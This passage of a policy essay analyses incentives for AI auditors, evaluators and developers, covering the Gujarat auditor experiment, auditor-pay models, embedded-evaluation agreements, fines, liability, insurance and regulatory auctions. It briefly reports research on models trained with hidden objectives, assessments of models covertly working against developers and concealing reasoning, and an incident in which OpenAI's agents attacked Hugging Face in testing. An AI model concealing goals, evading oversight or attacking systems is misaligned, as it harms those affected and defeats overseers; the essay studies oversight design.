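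Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams, none of which knew the goal, to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Such an exercise measures the catch rate assumed in the arithmetic above, and can show how much that rate depends on the auditors' access.

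### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, following a court order, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to file yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose its auditor from firms that the state's pollution regulator had certified, and paid the auditor itself.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

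- The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward a friendly report or withhold payment for a harsh one.
- Technical staff who did not work for the auditors went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these back-checks.

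Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which is hard to explain by bad instruments or honest mistakes.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so competence can't account for the difference. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, reduced theirs. Gujarat made random assignment part of its ordinary rules in 2015.

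The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment remove the auditor's reason to please the plant. Back-checks and the accuracy bonus give it a reason to measure properly. In theory an audit system needs both, since an auditor with no reason to please the plant could still make up its numbers without visiting.

### A few developers and scarce experts

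Central payment carries over to AI most easily. A regulator could collect a fee from every large developer and use the money to pay the auditors. This would work even if only one team could do a particular job.

Random assignment needs a pool of auditors, and the pool is small. But keeping the developer out of the choice matters more than randomness. If three teams are competent to examine a training run, choosing one at random keeps this year's findings from affecting who gets next year's contract, as long as the developer can reject the chosen team only for security reasons or a conflict of interest.

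Back-checks are harder for AI evaluations than they were in Gujarat, where an inspector could put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar number. A second team of AI evaluators could rerun stored tests on a saved version of the model or reread a random sample of transcripts, but much of an evaluator's work is judging what to look for. If pay depended on agreement with a second team, evaluators would have a reason to write what they expected that team to write. Planted violations avoid this problem because the regulator knows what is there to find.

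Staffing the second team also takes experts away from doing audits themselves. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, has about six people. Bova and his co-authors, whose model of auditor pay is described next, found that reducing the number of auditors in their simulations from 50 to about 10 did not change their results. Reducing the number of AI companies to about 10 made auditor incentives less effective, which is a reason for caution because only a few companies build the most capable models.

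In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. Most outside evaluation of AI developers is voluntary, and an honest report triggers no sanction. Better auditor pay would make reports more accurate, but the Gujarat results give little reason to expect developers to change their conduct unless a bad report can lead to a penalty.

### Bounties and vigilant payments

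Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that a government that can't tell good auditors from bad ones should pay every auditor and take the money back from those that miss something, which they call a vigilant incentive. They argue that paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch fails. The published version (Bova et al., 2024) renames bounties "adversarial incentives".

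In their model, auditors first decide whether to invest in good methods. The extra cost of being a good auditor is 1, and the government's payment *g* is 1.2. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor one never does. AI companies see which kind of auditor they have and then choose how safe to be. The auditor's profit depends on how the companies behave:

| Companies are | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Vigilant: good auditor | Vigilant: poor auditor |
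|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe whoever audits them | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe whoever audits them | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because it describes companies that good auditing can deter. A good auditor there has nobody to catch, so it never collects a bounty and loses its investment. A larger bounty doesn't help, and it makes things worse if poor auditors sometimes catch someone, because only they have unsafe companies to catch. Under the vigilant scheme, the good auditor keeps its 1.2 and the poor one has to give it back.

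In general, investing in good methods pays under the vigilant scheme when *g* exceeds the extra cost divided by 1 − *p*², where *p* is a poor auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. The chance is squared because companies compete in pairs and an auditor keeps the payment only if it catches both. If the extra cost is 1, *g* must exceed 1 when poor auditors catch no unsafe companies and 1.33 when they catch half.

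Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers. With bounties, no auditor invested, and companies remained unsafe when society would have preferred them to be safe. With vigilant payments, many but not all auditors invested. One reason, shown in the first row of the table, is that once companies are safe out of habit, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so auditors become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return.

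Progress is slow when the industry starts out unsafe because a good auditor then loses money unless *g* exceeds about 2.8 (second row). A government could pay that much, but it would then also support strict auditing where the risks are low, which slows companies down for little benefit. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation. They find that a catch rate of around 60% fits what society wants better than a higher one, though this depends on the risks and rewards they assumed.

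Imitation only roughly describes how a handful of rich companies make decisions, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may be more forward-looking. The vigilant scheme also depends on the government finding out what auditors missed, through incidents or its own monitoring. The table assumes that it always does. If it learns of only one missed violation in ten, a poor auditor that misses a violation keeps its payment nine times out of ten, and *g* must exceed 10 instead of 1. Serious AI failures are rare and developers can conceal them, so one in ten may be optimistic.

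This result doesn't count against Rahman's bonus for finding planted violations, though that bonus resembles a bounty. Ordinary bounties fail because once they deter violations, auditors have nothing to find. Planted violations always give a good auditor something to find, however well developers behave. The Gujarat bonus also avoided this problem, because it rewarded accurate readings, even when the factories were clean.

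### Who pays the embedded evaluators

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture resembles the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to lead its first embedded evaluation and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture would therefore risk more than an evaluation fee by publishing a damaging report. But it also has a reputation with other clients to protect, which could give it a reason to publish one anyway.

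A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions, which also asks for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting haven't been settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

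METR already works without payment from developers, apart from model access and computing. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's unpaid evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and METR then approved the final text. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI behaviour, isn't accepting payment for its pilot with OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

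These rules keep fees from influencing the auditor, but an unpaid evaluator can still lose its access. METR (2026) disclosed in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, were more candid after they investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that apart from OpenAI's redactions nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

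This is the renewal problem, although the investigators weren't protecting their income. They may have been right that a harsher report would have left the public with fewer investigations. But readers have to allow for the possibility that the next report will be gentler than the evidence warrants. If the law required developers to give evaluators access after serious incidents, evaluators would have no reason to soften their reports to keep it.

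### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced pilots with four organisations. Each has a different task and different terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months; models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI; two public reports |
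| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which the model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within that run; the scope of a further assessment, of monitoring, is still under discussion |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, and what they leave out | Six weeks from early December; no publication about models used only inside OpenAI; a follow-up planned for early 2027 |
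| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, and the attestation rule described earlier limits what it can publish from those conversations.

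Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms with some useful protections. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on every request for more access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

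The assessors' right to report refusals gives developers a reason not to withhold information, because readers who learn that OpenAI declined three requests can draw conclusions. Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work. However, assessors can only report refusals of requests they knew to make.

None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Zvi regards as an evaluator's main function. OpenAI decided with each assessor which questions to examine. A developer that can choose the questions can steer auditors away from its weak points, even if they answer honestly. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) similarly criticises the different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

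Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. According to Zvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings may well make models safer, but the public shouldn't count them as an audit.

Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the entire scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de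 la auditoría* (2026), relaying reporting by TechCrunch, notes that neither side publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. The research group Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

If a regulator or customer treated an inconclusive report as an adverse finding, just as it would an unjustified refusal, OpenAI would have a reason to widen Apollo's access until Apollo could reach a conclusion.

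### Why companies want confidentiality

Developers' worries about evaluators are at least partly legitimate. Reuters' sources said the companies feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one company could take its methods to a rival. The companies were considering having their own staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Technology companies routinely impose similar terms on other firms that see their secrets.

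The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a description of how a company rewards its models in training would help a competitor, but also help an outsider judge whether the training encourages cheating. Even a company that redacts in good faith will therefore sometimes remove what readers most need.

The negotiations centred on who would control what evaluators publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with control their methods, conclusions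 and publications, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval of full texts and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic's distinction would give the least freedom to firms without a record of working with the company, which seem to include Faculty. This makes some sense as protection against leaks, but it also means that an evaluator gains independence by satisfying the company it evaluates.

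A better way to protect secrets is to separate the people who see the evidence from those who read the public report. Transluce's full report will go to a committee that can judge whether a redaction hid something important, but the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI. A public agency bound by confidentiality could receive the same report. The company would lose nothing to competitors as long as the agency kept the report secure, and redactions in the public version would no longer hide anything from the regulator.

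### Licensing auditors

Several legislatures have considered licensing private auditors. In the usual design, the state sets safety outcomes, and licensed "independent verification organisations" compete to certify that developers meet them. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises this design because developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers, and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead.

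| Scheme | Who admits auditors | Who selects them | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill, July 2026) | Federal licensing | Developer | Compliance with a duty on the largest developers |
| California's SB 813 | State attorney general accredits the private body | Developer | Protection from lawsuits over harm |
| Connecticut's pilot | Consumer-protection department approves up to five | Developer | Help in court, without full protection |
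| California's AB 1405 | Auditors register with a state agency | Developer | No legal protection |
| Mandatory insurance | No special licence needed | Insurer | Cover for claims |

Reports conflict on whether SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers' essay treats it as having failed in the 2026 session, but according to other reports, the governor signed it in September. Connecticut's pilot became law in the spring of 2026. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, is the lightest scheme. It would create a public register of auditors and let people report an auditor's misconduct, which would help buyers avoid known offenders but give auditors no new reason to be thorough.

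Licensing auditors is not enough. In Gujarat, auditors certified by the pollution regulator reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Competition can make this worse, because auditors compete for developers' business partly by being lenient. The prospect of losing a licence restrains them only if the state rechecks their work. Developers will also pay more for a lenient audit when the certificate is more valuable, and SB 813's protection from lawsuits would make it very valuable.

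Insurance gives the auditor a reason to be careful, because an insurer that overlooks a danger pays for the harm. A developer would still look for a cheap policy, but an insurer that offered one after a careless inspection would risk its own capital. The proposal depends on whether insurers can price rare, very large losses and on how much cover the law requires. A state that prefers licensing could adopt the other half of the Gujarat system by assigning the licensed auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. None of the three licensing schemes in the table does this.

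### Employees as a source

A bounty could work for employees even though it fails for auditors. An auditor must invest in methods before it can catch anyone, so it needs an income even when developers behave well. Employees often learn of a violation, such as a skipped test, without looking for it, so they need only a reason to report it.

Employees are also harder to buy off than a single auditor. Suppose 50 people know that a developer skipped its safety programme, and each could collect 2 million for reporting it. Keeping them all quiet could cost up to 100 million, ten times what the developer saved. The developer can keep them quiet for less if they expect to lose their jobs for talking.

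This concern arose in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. According to Zvi's summary, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. On that account, the company enforced the kind of confidentiality rule that it also imposes on its assessors. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* tells employees to speak up about possible violations of law or policy and serious safety risks, and has sections on non-retaliation and on reporting outside the company.

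The employees see the episode as part of a retreat from outside scrutiny. Another of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, although Sam Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. Boise State Public Radio reports that Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI said it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

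The public statements don't establish what the three shared or whether the policy permitted it. Even if OpenAI was right, the remaining staff have learned that helping an outside investigator can lead to dismissal, and few of them will know exactly which disclosures were forbidden. A written list of what staff may tell an assessor would protect secrets and make staff less afraid to help.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among these recipients. Apollo's terms also require its assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved, so the employee can't remain anonymous.

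An anonymous channel to the assessors would be more useful, even if they could never quote from it. An employee could tell them which week of logs to read or which test results to ask for. The assessors could then establish the facts from those records, and Apollo's terms don't require OpenAI to attest to facts established that way.

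## Fines, liability, insurance and market rewards for developers

An honest audit report changes a developer's conduct only if it has consequences. A regulator can fine the developer, a court can award damages against it, an insurer can raise its premium, an agency can withhold approval, and customers can leave. Each of these ties money to a different part of the information that monitoring produces.

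| Instrument | Who pays | On what evidence | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The developer | A regulator's finding that the developer broke a rule | The cap in the law |
| Liability | The developer | Harm that a court traces to the developer | What the developer owns |
| Insurance | The developer pays premiums, and the insurer pays victims | The insurer's inspections, and claims after an accident | The amount of cover |
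| Reward for exceeding a standard | The regulator, for example through tax credits | A score on the regulator's test | The public budget |
| Market demand | Customers, through prices and fees | Failures that customers notice | What safety is worth to buyers |

### Fines

*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If breaking the rules raises the chance of the maximum fine by 50 percentage points, the fine deters any breach that saves less than €300 million.

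The maximum fine is far more than a safety programme is likely to cost, but a developer can also gain time by skipping the programme. Suppose a release will add €4 billion a year to profits, and skipping the tests brings it forward by a month. The developer gains about €333 million, so even the maximum fine is too small to deter this.

The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose it requires two independent adverse audits as proof, each with the accuracy assumed in the running example. This rule spares most careful developers, but it narrows the gap between careless and careful developers' chances of being fined from 50 to 35 percentage points. The maximum fine then deters carelessness that saves a developer up to €210 million.

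The €15 million floor applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. With a gap of 50 percentage points, it deters only violations that save up to €7.5 million, less than the €10 million saved by skipping the programme in the running example. A laboratory with plenty of investors' money and few customers could therefore expect to gain by skipping the programme and risking the fine. Fast growth also weakens the cap, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If turnover triples in a year, a cap of 3% is only 1% of current turnover.

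Belonging to a large group can raise a laboratory's maximum fine. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, the cap depends on the turnover of the whole group. A laboratory with a turnover of €1 billion would face a maximum of €30 million on its own, but €9 billion as part of a group with a turnover of €300 billion.

The Commission can also fine providers for supplying misleading information or refusing it access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A refusal is easy to prove, so nearly the whole €600 million works as a deterrent. But the law sets only a maximum, and if the Commission fined refusals lightly, a developer that had skipped its tests would refuse access.

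American state laws have much lower caps. California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's office. If breaking the law raises a developer's chance of being fined by 50 percentage points, a $3 million fine deters violations that save up to $1.5 million, roughly the cost of one moderately thorough audit. Prosecutors could deter more if they could count many violations, or if a court ordered a company to change its practices, as California is asking in its case against OpenAI.

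Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would rely on federally licensed auditors. Audit requirements increase the difference between a careless developer's chance of being fined and a careful developer's, but even a large difference gives developers little incentive to take care if the fine is small.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, has no fines and is not enforceable in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press and Forbes coverage of the signing. The audits could still matter if, for example, an insurer asked to see the auditor's report or a victim's lawyer cited a warning that the company ignored.

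### Damages beyond what a company can pay

A court can award damages without an audit. Under strict liability, it needs to establish only that the developer's model caused the harm and how large the harm was. Under a negligence rule, it must also judge how careful the developer was, which requires the same evidence a regulator needs.

In an earlier example, skipping a safety programme that costs $10 million raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Suppose the disaster would do $50 billion of harm and the developer owns assets worth $10 billion. The programme prevents $45 million of expected harm a year, so society gains from it. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so the programme saves it only $9 million in expected damages. That is less than the programme costs, so the developer skips it.

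Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Liability gives such a company little reason to limit the size of a disaster. A containment measure that reduced the harm from $50 billion to $15 billion would be worth nothing to a developer that either loss would bankrupt.

Damages also depend on victims knowing whom to sue. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent message may never learn which model wrote it. If courts could trace only half of all disasters to the responsible developer, the programme would save the developer $4.5 million instead of $9 million.

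*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes several other reasons why a company may take too little care. It may expect the government to rescue it, which economists call charity hazard. It may be racing for market share, or its founders may be overconfident. It may also spend too little on safety research that its rivals can use, because it would pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. Trout finds signs of these problems in the frontier AI industry, especially for catastrophic risks.

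### When insurance makes a developer safer

A law could require the developer to carry $50 billion of insurance. Without one, the developer has no reason to buy that much, since it would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

A full-cover premium that matched the risk would be $5 million a year for a developer that runs the programme and $50 million for one that doesn't. If the insurer can tell whether the developer runs the programme, the developer will run it, because spending $10 million saves $45 million in premiums.

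If the insurer can't tell whether the developer runs the programme, the premium is the same either way and the developer skips the programme. The developer also no longer risks its own $10 billion, so it has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, which is known as moral hazard. Trout says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to prevent losses more than offset this moral hazard.

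In practice, an insurer would have to inspect developers. With the audit from the running example, a $20 million surcharge after an adverse finding would be enough to make the programme worthwhile for a developer. But if all developers then run the programme, every adverse finding is a false alarm, and a rival insurer can win the customer by ignoring the finding. Competition would therefore undermine the surcharge, just as a regulator that could not commit to its fines would be tempted to waive them.

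The insurer can learn little from claims about what to charge. Even if it covered five developers and all of them skipped the programme, it would expect only one disaster every 200 years. It therefore has to judge their care from inspections, and it may know no more than a regulator about which practices prevent disasters.

Insurers can also make the policyholder pay part of each loss, refuse cover to a company that won't follow certain practices, fund safety research, or lobby for stricter rules. They can refuse a claim if the developer broke the policy's terms, which lets them postpone close inspection until after an accident, when they have one set of logs to read instead of many. But if a claim is refused, victims have to rely on the developer's own assets for compensation, as they would without insurance.

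Trout expects insurers to do the most good where a catastrophe would harm people who aren't the company's customers. Customers can leave if a product fails them, so the company already has a reason to be careful with them. Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies typically exclude. The mandate would encourage a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally one owned by its policyholders (a mutual). It would also bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure itself, because a captive with little money of its own would leave victims no better protected.

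A single insurer could keep its surcharge without losing customers to rivals. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have reason to want the others inspected. But the developers would also own the inspector, and might all prefer lenient terms if they expected the government to cover the largest losses.

Insurers don't always reduce risk. Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risk to gain market share, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from an insurance mandate, though it didn't fund the research.

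### Approval as a prize

Fines and damages give a developer no reason to do more than the rules require. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a contest that rewards developers for exceeding the requirements. Each company spends money to make its model compliant, then submits it to the regulator for scoring. Models below a minimum score can't enter the market. The regulator pairs the others at random, and the company with the higher score in each pair receives an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because losers don't get back what they spent.

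Suppose reaching the minimum costs 30 million. With only a minimum, every company that takes part spends exactly 30 million. Now add a reward that these companies value at between zero and 40 million, with every value in that range equally likely. A company that values it at *v* million does best to spend an extra *v*²/80 million. A company that values the reward at 20 million therefore spends an extra 5 million and wins half the time, while one that values it at 40 million spends an extra 20 million and almost always wins. The average extra spending is about 6.7 million.

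The reward also attracts companies that would otherwise stay out. A company whose release is worth 27 million would lose 3 million if it only met the minimum. If it values the reward at 20 million, it can expect 27 + 10 − 35 = 2 million from the auction, so it enters.

In simulations that drew companies' valuations from assumed distributions, Bornstein and colleagues found gains of about 20% in companies' spending on compliance and 15% in participation, compared with a minimum alone. The gain depends on how strict the minimum is. For one of these distributions, their formula gives an average of about 19% extra spending when the minimum costs a quarter of the most that approval and the reward could be worth to any company, and under 10% when it costs three-quarters of that amount.

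The two main assumptions in Bornstein and colleagues' model are that the regulator's test data come from the same distribution as the company's own and that every extra dollar spent on compliance raises the score. To support the second, they trained image classifiers on datasets in which the minority group's share ranged from 5% to 50%. A measure of unfairness between groups fell steadily from 22.6 to 9.4 as the share rose. Collecting more varied data costs money, so in this case spending more did improve the score.

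If companies can raise the score more cheaply by tuning to the test than by improving the model, the contest rewards whoever does the most tuning. The extra reward then makes matters worse, because it raises the stakes on a measure that should carry less weight. Noise in the score also weakens the incentive, because an extra million in spending changes the chance of winning by less. Bornstein and colleagues leave testing that companies can't evade to future work, but they suggest giving the regulator access to the model or its weights, with audits and the threat of legal action to keep companies honest.

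The auction could also fail if only a few developers enter year after year. They would recognise that outspending one another makes all of them worse off and might settle for scores just above the minimum.

### What customers pay for

Customers can reward developers for safety even without a regulator. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one company that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The company invests in safety before it negotiates its fees, and the agencies can then do further safety training of their own.

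Each agency aims for a certain level of safety. If the provider does more, the agencies do that much less, so total safety rises only once the provider's work alone exceeds their target. The provider still has a reason to invest, because its work saves the agencies money and it can charge them for part of the saving.

Suppose additional training would cost the provider 6 million and save each of ten agencies 1 million. If bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, it recovers only 5 million and doesn't do the training, even though the total savings of 10 million would exceed the cost. With twenty agencies, it would recover 10 million and do the training. A subsidy to the provider could correct the underinvestment.

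Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect, because an agency with a safer chatbot also takes customers from its rivals. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But strong competition can shrink profits so much that total safety investment falls.

The provider invests more if it charges a fixed subscription than if it charges for each unit of text the model processes. Fees that rise with use discourage the agencies from using the model, so the provider captures less of the benefit.

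Customers respond only to failures they can notice and blame on the firm. The paper covers everyday errors but excludes catastrophes, and its measure of market welfare leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital that isn't a customer of either company, the attack may not reduce either company's sales.

In the paper's model, a minimum safety level never lowers total safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. But this result assumes perfect enforcement. If the evidence is noisy and the fine is too small, a company can gain by missing the minimum.

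### When a rule for one company changes another

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a different model to show that a safety rule can make products less safe. In it, the developer of a general-purpose AI model decides how much to invest in safety and performance. A specialist then adapts the AI model for a particular use, such as health care, and the two share the revenue.

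In the numerical example, the companies split revenue equally, and each unit of final safety adds one unit of revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows only safety because performance works the same way in all three cases.

| Rule | Safety added by model maker | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Model maker's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
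| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Base model must reach 0.5 and final product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds safety until another unit would cost it more than its half of the revenue that unit brings in. If the law requires the final product to reach a safety level of 0.4, the model maker knows that the specialist will have to reach that level alone if necessary. The model maker therefore adds no safety and earns 0.20, instead of the 0.19 it earned by contributing. The product complies with the law but is less safe than it would be without the rule.

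In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the final product alone has this effect. A stricter minimum raises safety, but the specialist still does all the work until the minimum reaches about 0.75. Beyond that, the specialist would rather give up the product, so the model maker has to help.

Imposing requirements on both companies solves the problem. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more. They couldn't have achieved this by agreement without a rule that bound them both, because each would have gained by doing less than it had promised.

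Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic and each company would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, at least one weak rule will backfire. Letting the companies negotiate how to share the revenue doesn't prevent this. In 49,686 simulated games, rules backfired under all three bargaining methods they tried.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, weak rules for downstream firms do not backfire as they can in Laufer and colleagues' model, partly because the model maker is paid differently. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the model maker's share of revenue depends only on the safety of the final product, so once the law fixes that safety level, it earns nothing by making the downstream firm's work easier. In the market model, the companies negotiate the fee after the model maker has invested, so it can charge for the work it saves its customers.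 Weak rules for downstream firms are therefore more dangerous when contracts fix the model maker's share in advance.

Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for missing a minimum, which requires the regulator to measure safety accurately at both stages. If the regulator can test only the finished product, it can't enforce a requirement on the base model. That leaves only a rule on the finished product, which can backfire. The outcome is worse still if the model maker wrongly expects the regulator to enforce the rule. The model maker then adds no safety, and final safety falls to 0.25, the amount that pays for itself for the specialist.

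In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the effect to a law that requires restaurants to inspect all their ingredients but places no requirements on suppliers, who then relax their own checks. He notes that the EU's AI Act has requirements for both model providers and the companies that build on their models. He also says the research doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

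### Companies that leave

Strict rules can drive companies out in all three models. In the auction, a company won't take part if compliance costs more than the combined value of approval and a chance at a reward. In the supply-chain models, a strict requirement can lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

It is good when an unsafe developer leaves the market, but false alarms can also drive out careful ones. Suppose the developer with a turnover of €20 billion earns only €50 million a year in the EU, and the Commission imposes the maximum fine after every adverse finding. With a 10% rate of false alarms, the developer expects to pay €60 million a year in fines even if it does everything right, so it leaves. The Commission could reduce the expected fines to €6 million a year by requiring two adverse audits, or it could keep the single audit and fine the developer only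 the €20 million needed in the running example.

The AI Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market wherever they are based, so a developer wouldn't escape it by moving its headquarters. But a rule tied to sales does less to control what a company does before it sells anything. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and a developer could move such testing to a country with weaker rules.

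Customers can also switch to a supplier outside the regulator's reach. In June 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Within weeks, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had released Kimi K3 and made its weights public. The order concerned national security, not poor safety work, but a fine or a withheld approval could also take a model off the market. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are public, and its developer can't withdraw it if a regulator later finds a problem.

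## Training rewards for models watched by imperfect monitors

Regulators, insurers and customers can put pressure on a developer, but the developer still has to get its models to behave. During training, the developer is the principal and the model is the agent.

"Incentive" has a narrower meaning for a model than for a company. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable. The model need not reason about rewards. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) similarly treats "AI preferences" as shorthand for coherent AI behaviour. Under these definitions, the arithmetic of fines and audits can apply to models, as long as training pushes behaviour towards whatever earns the most reward.

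### A solver and its auditor

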